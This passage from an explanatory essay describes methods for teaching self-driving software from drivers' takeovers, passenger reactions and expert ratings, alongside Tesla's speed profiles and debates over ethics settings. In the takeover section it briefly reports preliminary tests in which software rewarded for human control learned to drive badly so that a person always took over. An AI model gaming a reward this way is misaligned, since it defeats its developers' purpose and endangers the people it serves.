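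The difficult step is working out what the reaction was about. In one proposed version, the system compares its performance on each objective with an ideal level and multiplies the gap by the strength of the reaction. A threshold is meant to keep it from responding to trivial signals. In a car, a loud gasp during a close, fast pass of a cyclist would change the weight given to both clearance and speed if both were far from ideal. But the passenger may have gasped because she feared for the cyclist, disliked the speed or saw a message on her phone. A gasp is even more ambiguous than a turn of the wheel, and there are no words to clarify it.

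Harland and colleagues say that choosing a new policy is "strictly not a learning process", because the policies themselves don't change. But the system would still infer what its user wants from her behaviour and remember it for next time, which is a form of value learning. It would also use the average preferences of its existing users to choose a better default for new ones. The system would learn these preferences during use, but the skills to act on them would have to come from the earlier training. The network by Surmann and colleagues, published the following year, is close to the kind of adjustable policy this requires, but it can't read a passenger's reactions.

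The framework is meant to cover human values broadly, and its objectives could include other people's safety as well as comfort. But Harland and colleagues reported no experiment, so they have not shown that a system could learn either moral values or driving style this way. They recognise that a system that learns from reactions must first do something the user dislikes, and that correcting its behaviour afterwards may not make up for the harm. They recommend also trying to predict preferences in advance, and having the system explain its changes and repair any damage where it can.

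For a car, this suggests using reactions to adjust behaviour that happens often and does little harm each time, such as sharp braking. The framework keeps a separate profile for each user and loads it when that person returns. If two passengers reacted differently to the same overtaking manoeuvre, their profiles would differ, but the car would still have to choose one path for both.

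## Learning from a driver's takeovers

At level 2, a driver has to take control whenever the software drives badly. Each takeover also gives developers evidence of how the car should have driven, without the driver having to compare clips. The record includes the situation, the action the software proposed and the action she took instead. The simplest way to learn from it is to copy her action, but this ignores the action she rejected and all the driving she didn't interrupt.

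### Giving each action a value

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use all of this information. They train a network to estimate Q, a number for how good an action is in a given situation, including what it leads to. Reinforcement learning programs usually work out Q from a reward function. Peng and colleagues have no reward function and get the numbers from takeovers instead. While the driver is in control, the network's error, or loss, is:

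takeover loss = (Q of her action − 1)² + (Q of the software's action + 1)²

Training reduces this loss by pushing the value of her action towards 1 and the value of the rejected action towards −1. A second loss applies at every moment, including when the software is driving:

spreading loss = (Q of the action taken − 0.99 × the highest Q available at the next moment)²

An action's value is slightly below that of the best action available afterwards. If the driver's correction is worth 1, the action just before it is worth 0.99, and an action ten steps earlier is worth about 0.90. The network also gives similar values to similar situations, so a few takeovers can influence driving in places where nobody intervened. The software then picks the action with the highest value.

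The second formula can give a high value to the mistakes that lead up to a takeover. Suppose the car drifts towards a cyclist for a second before the driver steers away. Because a good action was still available at the end, the formula gives the drift a high value too, unless the drift is similar enough to the rejected action that the network gives it a lower value.

A simpler scheme would give the software a reward of 1 whenever a person was in control. Peng and colleagues found in preliminary tests that software trained this way learned nothing useful. It could earn the most by driving so badly that the person always took over.

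They recruited five college students, all with driving licences and experience of video games. The students supervised software in three driving simulators (MetaDrive, CARLA and a version of the game *Grand Theft Auto V*) and in MiniGrid, a simple world of rooms and doors. These are the results for MetaDrive with a keyboard, in which each step lasts a tenth of a second:

| Method | Steps involving a person | Total training steps | Successful test drives |
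|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, which copies people's corrections | 39,000 | 51,000 | 4.5% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression, which copies them with extra weight | 35,800 | 45,000 | 46.5% |
| HACO, an earlier method that also learns from takeovers | 19,200 | 40,000 | 13.9% |
| Proxy value propagation | 14,600 | 40,000 | 85.7% |
| TD3, reinforcement learning with a written reward | None | 1,000,000 | 70% |

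With proxy value propagation, the person drove for about 24 minutes in total. In CARLA, the person drove for 6,600 of the 24,000 steps, and the method succeeded in 73% of test drives, compared with 60% for the best competing method. In the *Grand Theft Auto* simulator, training took 16 minutes.

A drive counted as successful if it reached its destination, even if the car hit something on the way. In the MetaDrive tests, software trained by proxy value propagation averaged 0.90 crashes per drive, compared with 0.47 for TD3 and 0.39 for a human driver. It was safer than TD3 during training, when it had about 77 crashes and TD3 had about 1,740. Peng and colleagues also reported the best version saved during each experiment, which tends to make a method look better than it is, and they ran fewer repeat experiments for the rival methods that involved people than for the other methods. These choices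 probably don't explain the gaps in success, which are large.

The students knew the goal of each task and how the researchers would score it. The experiment therefore shows that takeovers can teach software to drive to a destination, but not that the software learned how much risk or delay each student would accept.

### Forecasting where the rejected action leads

A careful driver takes over early, so the record contains few examples of the dangerous situations she prevented. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) fills this gap with forecasts. Once a second, the program predicts the car's path over the next second if it keeps doing what it is doing, and draws the path as dots on the driver's screen. She takes over if the path looks bad. The program then assumes she would also prefer her action to the software's at each of the next few points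 on the forecast path.

Training combines two losses. In these formulas, π(a | s) is how likely the software is to choose action a in situation s, and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)):

imitation loss = −log π(her action | actual situation)

preference loss = −log σ(β × log π(her action | forecast situation) − β × log π(rejected action | forecast situation))

The second, the preference loss, uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, with β times the logarithm of each action's likelihood as that action's score. Cai and colleagues set β to 0.1. If the software is ten times as likely to choose the rejected action as the driver's, the loss is 0.81. If training reverses those odds, the loss falls to 0.58.

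The program has to guess that the driver's correction would still be right further along the path. In MetaDrive it worked best with four forecast steps, or 0.4 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers between five and six metres in that time, so a gentle swerve that clears a cyclist from 20 metres away might not clear him from 14. Cai and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the amount by which the software performs worse than the driver is at most proportional to:

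√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε is the error left after training. δ_pref measures how much the copied corrections differ from what the driver would do at the forecast points, and δ_dist measures how much the situations in the training data differ from those the software meets. Longer forecasts reduce δ_dist but increase δ_pref. In the tests, success rose as the researchers extended the forecast from two steps to four and eventually fell when they extended it further.

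Five university students took part in this study too. After 10,000 steps of training in MetaDrive, which took 12 minutes, the software succeeded in 76% of test drives with 2,900 human steps. Proxy value propagation succeeded in 46% with 4,900 human steps, and the other five interactive or takeover-based methods did no better than 45%. But proxy value propagation had reached 92% when Peng and colleagues trained it for 40,000 steps with a gamepad, the device Cai and colleagues used. The comparison therefore shows that forecasting speeds up learning, but doesn't show that it produces a better driver in the end.

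In many of the other tests, a trained network stood in for the person. With this substitute, predictive preference learning reached a success rate of 80% after 6,000 steps, close to the substitute's own 83%. When the researchers replaced the rejected actions in the preference data with random ones, success after 10,000 steps fell from 81% to 38%. The software therefore learned a good deal from the rejected actions that it didn't learn from the driver's own actions. A version that assumed all other traffic would stand still reached 78%, so the forecasts didn't need to be sophisticated.

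### Letting the software call for help

Both methods require someone to watch continuously. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, have the software decide when to hand over control. Their system, SAGE, calculates two numbers that they call fear and curiosity. Fear combines the predicted chance of a safety violation with the system's uncertainty about its own predictions:

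fear = β × predicted danger + (1 − β) × uncertainty

Here β is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the β in the preference loss. Curiosity is the gap between what the system predicted would happen next and what happened. A large gap lowers the level of fear at which the system calls an expert, which can be a person or another program.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that predicted danger is 0.3 and uncertainty is 0.5. If the two count equally, fear is 0.4. On a familiar road the threshold might be 0.5, and the software would keep driving. On an unfamiliar road it might be 0.3, and the expert would take over. SAGE then learns from the expert's actions, weighting each by exp(Q of the expert's action − Q of the software's action). An expert action that SAGE estimates to be one point better than its own gets a weight of 2.7, and one that it estimates to be one point worse gets 0.37.

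In the simulated driving tests, the experts were trained programs, although one had learned from human demonstrations and corrections. On 100 test scenarios based on Waymo recordings, with other cars altered to behave dangerously, SAGE collided in 13.2% and a standard reinforcement learning program in 43.8%. Part of that gap may come from the expert's help, which the standard program didn't have.

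The field tests used a small wheeled robot that navigated indoors by lidar at less than half a metre per second. It reached its goal in all 80 trials, 20 in each of four obstacle courses, compared with 70 under HG-DAgger. In one course, another vehicle kept moving across the robot's path, and the researchers deployed and retrained the robot nine times. At first it needed the expert, which usually stopped the robot abruptly. It gradually learned to pass behind the moving vehicle instead, which was smoother than the expert's response.

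This is good evidence that a machine can improve through repeated use, but the tests used only one small course with the same obstacle. Hu and colleagues do not identify the expert in the field tests. They also wrote the robot's reward function themselves, which gave 100 points for reaching the goal and deducted 100 for a collision. The expert helped the robot earn that reward, so the nine cycles improved its skill without teaching it anyone's values.

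*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) also lets the software decide when a person should take over. The program learns to predict when the person would intervene and asks for a demonstration at those moments. As its actions come to match the person's, it asks less often. The person no longer has to watch all the time, but if the program fails to recognise a danger, nobody may be ready to intervene. Peng and colleagues had earlier made this criticism of systems that wait for the software to ask.

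### Why drivers take over

Peng and colleagues told their students to intervene if the car seemed to be in danger, broke a traffic rule or did anything they would not have done themselves. Their program treats all three kinds of takeover the same way. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the network that stood in for a person took over when a crash was forecast, but also when the car was going too slowly. If the software waited behind a cyclist and an impatient driver took over to squeeze past, proxy value propagation would push the value of the close pass towards 1 and the value of waiting towards −1, just as if she had corrected a dangerous mistake.

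Many takeovers appear to have little to do with danger. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier road study in which drivers explained why they intervened. The most common reason was that they wanted the car to drive differently when no other traffic was involved, for example to take a curve at another speed. Further analysis found that drivers intervened consistently at a few places but not at similar places elsewhere. They may have done so out of habit, or because they knew something about those places that the car did not.

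Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, analysed driver takeovers in cars on the road in three Chinese cities. Navigation problems, such as missing a turn, accounted for 35.8%, lane changes for 33.5% and avoiding obstacles for 22.3%. These categories describe what went wrong, so they can't show how many drivers acted out of fear. The clearest evidence of impatience comes from research with robots. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that people intervened when a robot seemed to be making slow progress, and that their corrections were often not the best available.

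Asking the driver why she took over would help. The program by Abi Nader and colleagues uses the driver's words to work out which effect of her steering she intended. But if she answered "hurry up", that would only confirm that she was impatient. Someone would still have to decide whether her impatience should change how the car treats cyclists.

### Late and exaggerated corrections

Even a driver with a good reason to intervene may react late and then brake or accelerate harder than she would want the car to. Schwager and colleagues, most of whom work at Porsche, allow for both problems in a level 1 system that controls only speed. If a driver presses the accelerator for 60 metres, their algorithm starts the change 30 metres earlier, though never more than three seconds earlier. It then averages her speed with the car's original speed and smooths the result. If the car planned 50 km/h and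 she drove at 60, it will drive at 55 next time. If she still isn't satisfied, she can intervene again.

In a driving simulator, 43 regular users of driver assistance were significantly more satisfied with the adaptive system than with the ordinary one, and intervened significantly less often. This is better evidence about preferences than the success rates in MetaDrive, because the people who gave the corrections also judged the result. But it is evidence only about the speeds drivers prefer. The ordinary system never exceeds the speed limit, but a driver can raise its set speed by, say, 5 km/h, and the adaptive version remembers this for the next trip. Nothing in the algorithm keeps the learned speed within the legal limit. If a driver likes to speed past a school, a system that learned to do this would score better on both measures, because the driver would be more satisfied and intervene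 less.

Ren and colleagues also move corrections earlier, in steps of half a second, but they treat the results as candidates. A second network scores these alongside variations of the software's own plans, which might be better if the driver didn't need to intervene. The program changes its training example only if a candidate scores clearly higher than the path the car took. They trained the software on 11,162 takeovers and tested it in simulations reconstructed from real traffic. Success rose from 70.9% to 81.6%, more than twice the gain from simply copying the drivers, which raised it to 75.3%.

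However, the problem still affects the scoring network to some extent. One part of its training lowers the score of the path the car took whenever the driver took over within the next six seconds, whatever the reason. An unnecessary takeover therefore counts against the driving before it, although other parts of the training may outweigh this.

### What silence means

Peng and colleagues take a lack of intervention as a sign that the driver approves, and acknowledge that this assumes she is paying attention throughout. In the Tempe crash, the operator was apparently watching television, so a program that learned this way would have recorded most of the car's approach to Elaine Herzberg as acceptable driving.

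When a driver doesn't take over, how much that reveals about her preferences depends on how likely she was to react. Suppose a car passes close to a cyclist, and a researcher thinks the driver is equally likely to mind or not. Using invented numbers, suppose also that when she is watching, she takes over 80% of the time if she minds and 5% of the time if she doesn't. If she is watching and does nothing, the researcher's estimate of the chance that she minds should fall from 50% to 17%. If she is distracted half the time and never reacts while distracted, it should fall only to 38%. If she is asleep, it should stay at 50%.

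A program could make this calculation if it had a model of when people intervene. *MILE* (2025) proposes one intended to capture how interventions come about and how satisfied the user is when she leaves the system alone. In a car, such a model would also need an estimate of the driver's attention. But even an attentive driver might do nothing about a fault because she is used to it.

Peng and colleagues calculate how much harm an imperfect supervisor could allow during training. If κ is how often she misses a bad action, ε is how often her own actions are bad and ψ is the share of the time she is in control, the total of bad actions, with later ones counting less, is at most:

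(κ + ε × ψ) / (1 − γ)

If a driver misses bad actions 1% of the time, makes mistakes 5% of the time and is in control 30% of the time, the limit is 2.5 with their γ of 0.99. If she becomes distracted and misses 5%, the limit rises to 6.5. But the formula covers only what happens while she is supervising, not what the software will have learned from her mistakes.

### Bad teachers and people without controls

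The software learns from a tired or reckless driver's takeovers in the same way as from a good driver's. Peng and colleagues say that poor demonstrations damage learning, but report no experiment with tired or reckless drivers. Their sessions lasted no more than an hour, with at least three hours' rest afterwards, so they are weak evidence about a commuter at the end of a long day. Cai and colleagues likewise assume that the person always knows the best correction and makes it accurately.

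One accidental result shows how easily a system can learn the wrong lesson from a takeover. Students with a gamepad tended to push the stick as far as it would go, though they presumably did not want a wilder ride. HACO learned from these extreme movements and failed every test drive, but it succeeded in 36% of them when students used a steering wheel. Proxy value propagation, which limits how high a value can go, succeeded in 92% with the gamepad and 81% with the wheel.

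The methods that filter out bad takeovers all need a separate standard for judging which takeovers are bad. Peng and colleagues suggest a separate penalty for dangerous actions. SAGE scores demonstrations using a reward function that engineers wrote, and gives less weight to those that score badly. Ren and colleagues train their scoring network partly on the driving of experts. These are sensible ways to stop a reckless driver from teaching a car to tailgate, but whoever sets the standard also decides which drivers' preferences count as mistakes. The same filter could exclude a driver who leaves cyclists more room than the experts do.

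A passenger in a level 4 taxi without controls can't take over, whatever she thinks of the driving, so the lack of a takeover reveals even less about her views than it would about a distracted driver's. She could speak or rate the trip, but neither would show the car what to do instead. A system like SAGE could call a remote worker for help, if one could respond in time. The car would then learn from the worker's idea of good driving, while the passenger bore the risk.

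## Learning from users in commercial vehicles

Most of the experiments so far used simulators, and several involved only a few students. Companies that sell cars or run taxis have far more users and can draw on people's judgement in four ways.

| Practice | What people do | What changes | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | The driver picks a driving style from a menu | Her own car, until she picks another | Detailed, in Tesla's manuals |
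| Individual adaptation | The driver uses the car as usual | Her own car, which adjusts to her | Memory for a few choices; the rest is research |
| Fleet retraining | Drivers take over, and their cars send recordings to the maker | The software in every car | General statements, few details |
| Rating | Trained raters score possible paths | Any software trained on the scores | Detailed, in a paper from Waymo |

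Although a car doesn't learn from its settings, they are the owner's most direct control over how it behaves toward other people.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout. According to the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page of Tesla's US owner's manual, the car stores the driver's most recent choice of driving style in her profile. It also stores, for each destination, whether she wanted to park or stop at the kerb. The system that Porsche engineers tested in a simulator goes further than storing explicit choices, because it adjusts its speed after a driver intervenes, but it was a research prototype. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025), which analysed 641 papers, still placed deep personalisation among the goals for the next stage of development.

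### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla has offered driving styles for several years. *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* (Nedelea, 2022) described three: Chill, Average and Assertive. In two of them, the car would roll through stops where the law required it to halt. Tesla disabled the rolling stops in a recall in early 2022, after NHTSA raised the matter.

By April 2025 drivers could choose between three profiles, Chill, Standard and Hurry. Tesla let them separately set the percentage by which the car could exceed the speed limit. Later that year it added a slower profile, Sloth, and a faster one, Mad Max. Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a third-party copy of the release notes, includes the line "The more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed." The scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which had adjusted the exact speed margin, now switched between profiles.

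| Profile | Speed | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Under the speed limit | More cautious choice of lane than Chill |
| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes | Very few |
| Standard | Normal, matching the flow of traffic | Not described |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent than Hurry |

In a later edition of the manual, Tesla changed Sloth's description to "at or below the speed limit". Neither edition gives a figure for any profile, so a driver choosing between Hurry and Mad Max can't learn from the manual how far over the limit each will go.

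In October 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla about its Mad Max driver assistance mode after drivers reported on social media that it could exceed speed limits. According to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025), the agency said the person behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law. Tesla had meanwhile promoted the mode by reposting a social media post that praised its pace and described it more vividly than the manual does.

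### Europe's argument over 50%

Tesla's European cars don't have the named profiles. In the manual for the Netherlands, Tesla describes a speed offset, which sets the car's maximum speed a fixed percentage above the speed limit it detects. A second setting lets the car adjust its maximum speed according to what it detects on the road. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the system in April 2026, with an offset of up to 50%.

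According to Finland's transport regulator, Traficom (2026), the offset Tesla wanted is a ceiling, below which the car still adapts its speed to the situation. Supporters of the feature said that a car that misreads a sign might otherwise travel too slowly, and that one that keeps strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. Traficom observed that the offset also makes intentional speeding possible, although in Finland the car could not exceed the motorway maximum of 120 km/h.

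trend.at's *Schweden zweifelt an Teslas Fahrerassistenzsystem FSD* (2026) reported that Sweden's transport administration, in a letter of 30 April, proposed voting against European Union (EU) approval of Tesla's FSD system unless Tesla switched off the function that allowed speeding. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that EU governments should reject two of the system's speed functions.

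Tesla then asked RDW to approve a lower cap. Afonso (2026) reported on 3 November, in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, that RDW had agreed. The request weakens the argument that drivers needed the larger margin, though Tesla may simply have wanted to win votes. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, EU governments might vote on 15 December on the system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving.

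### Comfort for the driver, risk for other people

A faster profile gets the driver to her destination sooner, and she may enjoy the ride more. The risk to people outside the car depends on where she uses it. Suppose three cars brake for a child at the same point on a street with a 50 km/h limit, with the same grip as in the earlier examples. The first is travelling at the limit, the second 10% over it and the third 50% over it. The first stops after 12 metres. At that spot, the second is still moving at about 23 km/h and the third at about 56 km/h, which is faster than the first was going when it began to brake.

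The offset permits such speeds but doesn't require them, and software that slows down near children might never use the full margin there. Driving slowly on a motorway can also put people at risk if everyone else is going faster and has to change lanes. Choosing a faster setting than Sloth is therefore not always a decision to endanger others. The difference between Chill and Standard may be mostly about comfort. Hurry and Mad Max are harder to defend that way, because they add lane changes as well as speed, and each lane change involves other drivers who gain nothing from it. This resembles the social dilemma Bonnefon and his co-authors found in their surveys, since each driver saves a little time by choosing the faster car but shares the road with everyone else who chose it.

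A developer couldn't infer a driver's values from her choice of Tesla's Mad Max profile. She may be willing to put others at risk, she may trust the software to keep them safe at any speed, or she may have chosen it because the Standard profile stayed behind slow lorries. To separate these motives, Tesla would have to tell drivers how much risk each profile poses to other people and then see whether they still chose Mad Max.

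Tesla would first have to know the answer, and no public figures from Tesla, NHTSA or RDW appear to separate crashes by profile. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, from June 2026, describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and a comparison with recent Teslas that lacked the system. It also says that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It doesn't define a relevant incident, and the total combines drivers who set no offset with drivers who set 50%. Traficom said that officials had assessed the effects of speeding with the system, but gave no results.

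NHTSA has collected more detail on traffic violations. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). It had 58 reports of cars running red lights, entering the wrong lane and similar violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In December, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) for the miles driven with FSD engaged and for 33 items about each incident, such as the software version and the car's speed at the first warning, but not the speed profile. It also asked for Tesla's logs, which might contain the profile, but calculating a rate for each profile would also require splitting the mileage by profile.

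A simple comparison of crash rates would still be misleading, because people who choose Mad Max probably drive differently in other ways and on different roads. Changes that Tesla makes for everyone would be more informative. Many drivers presumably kept the new default when Tesla changed it from Standard to Sloth, and the European cap fell to 10% for all drivers at once. If Tesla released the data and researchers could allow for other software changes, they could look for changes in speeds and crashes around those dates. Comparing American and European drivers would not work as well, because the two versions run different software and are not directly comparable, according to an RDW warning reported by Just Auto.

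When a driverless taxi speeds, there is no driver to hold responsible. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The evidence so far is three videos, and the file lists no crashes. If the allegation is true, NHTSA could not answer, as it did about Mad Max, that the person behind the wheel must obey the limit.

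### What happens to takeovers and video

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in 2019 that all the company's customers were in effect training its network. Tesla is much less specific in its US manual page for drivers, where it tells them that takeovers are expected and don't count as misuse, and that the software improves through updates sent to the car. Tesla does not say there whether it trains on a particular takeover, how it tells a good correction from a bad one, or whether a driver's objection ever changes her own car.

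The page does disclose one use of other people's driving. The car sets its speed using "historical data from other Tesla vehicles", along with the chosen profile, map data, posted limits and surrounding traffic. Tesla doesn't explain what the data contain or how heavily they are weighted. If Teslas usually travelled at 58 km/h on a street with a limit of 50, software that moved towards the usual speed would learn that habit from the drivers, with no input from the people who live on the street.

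Tesla probably records enough to learn much more. For each alleged crash, NHTSA asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, using any available logs and video. The timeline was to include the software's planned movements and the driver's steering, braking and acceleration. A program like the one by Peng and colleagues could learn from such a record. But the request shows only what NHTSA hoped to find in the logs, and isn't evidence that Tesla uses them this way.

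If Tesla does train on corrections, the car's controls would affect what the system learned. Pressing the brake switches FSD off, while pressing the accelerator leaves it running. A driver who finds the car too fast therefore produces a clear takeover, while one who finds it too slow may only press the accelerator lightly. In the Dutch manual, Tesla warns that pressing the accelerator can stop the system from braking for obstacles or giving way to pedestrians. A developer who treated each press as a request to drive faster would be learning from moments when the system might not have braked or given way.

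The same NHTSA investigation documents one case in which a fault on the road led to a change. Several cars had gone through a red light at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action there. The agency doesn't explain whether Tesla retrained the software, corrected a map or did something else. In any case, Tesla was fixing an error rather than learning a preference, because the law already required cars to stop at a red light.

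The study by Ren and colleagues in China describes retraining in more detail than Tesla's manuals do. But their program pooled drivers' takeovers to train shared software, so an owner would have contributed to an average without getting a car that suited her better. Chinese makers that advertise cars as learning from their owners would also need to show that a particular owner's corrections changed her car and that she preferred the result.

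### Waymo's rated paths

Waymo has published a method that doesn't depend on drivers. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of rare situations such as cyclists losing control, a flock of birds on the road and a falling scooter. They selected the scenes using software and then human reviewers, keeping about 0.03% of 6.4 million miles of driving in one test.

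For each scene in the rated part of the collection, a rater finds the moment when the car must decide what to do. A prediction program generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and an automatic filter usually reduces them to fewer than twelve. Raters choose three that differ from one another, including at least one they consider appropriate. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults.

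Waymo chose these deductions, which are moral weights. Under the basic rules, braking needlessly and then hesitating loses as many points as a near miss. A path whose only fault was a near miss would score 8, above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. Raters may have been stricter in practice, since many of the third-ranked paths scored below 6. The paper doesn't report how often two raters agreed.

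The rater feedback score then measures how closely a program's own path matches the rated ones. For each rated path, the calculation is:

score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the sideways or lengthways distance between the two paths divided by the tolerance for that direction, whichever result is larger. At 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or more, the tolerance is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. The tolerances shrink at lower speeds, to half these values at walking pace. The program gets the best of its three scores at each of the two times, and the final score is the average of the two, with a minimum of 4.

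Suppose raters give 10 points to a path that passes a cyclist with plenty of room. After three seconds, a program's path is 0.8 metres closer to the cyclist than the rated path, which is within the tolerance, so it scores 10. After five seconds, it is 10.8 metres too far ahead, or 1.5 times the tolerance, so it scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, about 3.2. If neither of the other rated paths is a better match, the final score is the average, 6.6.

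The score would therefore miss much of the trade-off in the first section's cyclist example. If the best-rated path leaves the cyclist 1.5 metres of space, a program that leaves him 0.6 metres at the three-second mark can still get full marks for that point. And because the minimum score is 4, a path straight into him can score as well as one that harmlessly takes the wrong turning.

Programs from outside teams scored between 7.5 and 8.0. The best, Poutine, reached 7.99 after reinforcement learning with the rater score as its reward. AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded drive, reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute Poutine's larger gain from this training to its reward. That is plausible, but the two programs also learned from different data, and Poutine had the advantage of training on the same score that decided the ranking. The ranking does show that copying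 a recorded drive is a poor substitute for judgement. WayNet was among the closest to the recorded drives, yet it ranked below most of the others on the raters' scores.

In the test, each of these programs proposed a path for a recorded moment. None drove a car, so nobody saw how other road users would have reacted. Xu and colleagues also don't say that Waymo's taxis learn from these ratings.

Unlike in trolley-style dilemmas, raters had to find at least one acceptable path in each scene. A program can therefore do well by looking for that path, whereas a visitor to the Moral Machine could only choose a victim. The raters judged from outside the car, had no journey to finish, and could replay the scene to see what everyone else did next, so they were better placed than a hurried driver to consider the cyclist. But they applied a company's list of faults, which neither the cyclist nor the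 passenger helped write.

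## Whose values should the car learn?

A car that learns from its owner gets no feedback from the cyclists it passes, although they bear part of the risk. Members of the Moral Machine team have illustrated the problem with invented figures, in which conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Self-driving cars would kill 20 people in total under either of two programs: 15 passengers and 5 cyclists under program A, or 1 passenger and 19 cyclists under program B. Passengers who cared only about their own safety would prefer B, and software that learned from them alone would move towards it, though B would save only one more cyclist than conventional cars.

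This can happen even when passengers aren't selfish. They feel every hard stop, but a passenger looking at her phone may not notice the car passing half a metre from a cyclist. Her feedback would then include complaints about braking but none about the cyclist.

### A setting for each owner

Millar wanted the people who use a car to decide whom it protects, as patients decide about their own treatment. In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an ethics setting called the ethical knob, which lets users choose how a car weighs its occupants against other people. Daniel Sell's master's thesis (2023) describes the knob's three positions. In the altruist position the car puts other people's lives before those of its occupants, in the egoist position it does the opposite, and in the impartial position it counts everyone equally.

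If reasonable people disagree about what a car should do, arguably neither the government nor a manufacturer has the authority to decide for all of them, which is a reason to let each owner choose the setting. A personal setting also makes it clear who made the choice. Without one, an engineer decides whether the car will sacrifice its owner, and the owner may never learn what the engineer chose.

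But, like Millar's comparison with patients, this argument is weaker when the choice puts someone else's life at risk, so it supports the altruist setting much more strongly than the egoist one. Learning from an owner's takeovers raises the same problem, because if she keeps correcting the car in her own favour, its weights move towards the egoist setting without anyone having chosen it.

### How individual choice can leave everyone worse off

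Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that even selfish people should want the state to take this choice away from them. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on their article, explains their example. Three people are travelling in two cars, one alone and two together. In an unavoidable crash, one of the cars determines which car's occupants die. If that car minimises deaths, only the lone traveller dies. If it protects its own occupants, one person dies half the time and two die the other half, an average of 1.5 deaths.

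The example also gives each traveller's chance of dying, assuming that she is equally likely to be any of the three people and that either car is equally likely to make the decision.

| Her setting | Everyone else's setting minimises deaths | Everyone else's setting protects the occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Protects the occupants | 17% | 50% |

Each person lowers their own risk by about 17 percentage points by choosing the protective setting, whatever the others choose. But if they all choose it, each faces a 50% risk instead of the 33% they could have had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because the selfish choice benefits each person individually but leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Gogoll and Müller concluded that governments should require a single setting that minimises harm to everyone affected. Bracanović writes in *No Ethics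 Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* that Gogoll and Müller expected even well-meaning owners to switch to the selfish setting eventually, once they realised that others were taking advantage of them.

The table counts only the traveller's own survival. Her setting matters only when she is alone and her car decides, and then the choice is between her life and two others. If she values a stranger's life at more than half her own, she will choose to minimise deaths whatever everyone else does.

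The evidence on whether people are that generous is mixed. Bonnefon and his co-authors found that people approved of self-sacrificing cars more than they wanted to buy them, and Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% would sacrifice a child to save themselves. But when Krügel used interactive pictures of ordinary traffic in a representative German survey, participants were willing to take some risk to benefit other road users. So the dilemma may be weaker for everyday risks than for certain death.

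A bigger limitation is that everyone in the example is in a car. Any of them could be the lone traveller, so they all gain from a rule that saves the larger number. A person who drives everywhere has less to gain from a rule that protects pedestrians, and a pedestrian has no setting to choose. Gogoll and Müller left open whether the people affected should include pedestrians. Without that shared interest, the case for a common rule has to rest on fairness to people who never agreed to the risk.

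### Doing without a setting

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that an owner who programs her car to run over strangers to save herself treats them merely as a means, and so does a state that programs every car to sacrifice the few for the many. A mandatory setting also takes a moral decision away from the people whose lives depend on it.

Bracanović adds an objection that utilitarians might accept. In a thought experiment by John Harris, a computer picks healthy people at random, and doctors kill them so that their organs can save several patients each. More people survive, but everyone lives in fear of the lottery. Bracanović thinks people would fear cars with a mandatory setting in a similar way. He offers no measurements of this fear, and it might be slight if the cars made dying on the road much less likely.

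Bracanović's solution is to give cars no rules for choosing one life over another. This is possible for extreme crashes, but a planner still needs weights for ordinary driving. In the earlier cyclist example, a planner that only minimised total risk passed close to the cyclist and put most of the risk on them, so it wasn't neutral. His arguments are stronger against ranking victims than against deciding publicly how to share everyday risks.

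### Putting society in the loop

Iyad Rahwan, who helped create the Moral Machine, proposed "society in the loop", which would add a social contract to the human in the loop. The groups affected by a system would agree on how it should trade off their interests, then check that it follows the agreement. For cars, his team suggested that ethicists and lawyers propose how the cars should behave and that behavioural scientists measure what the public expects. Regulators would monitor the cars on the road, report the results to engineers and citizens, and use penalties or other incentives to change what companies do.

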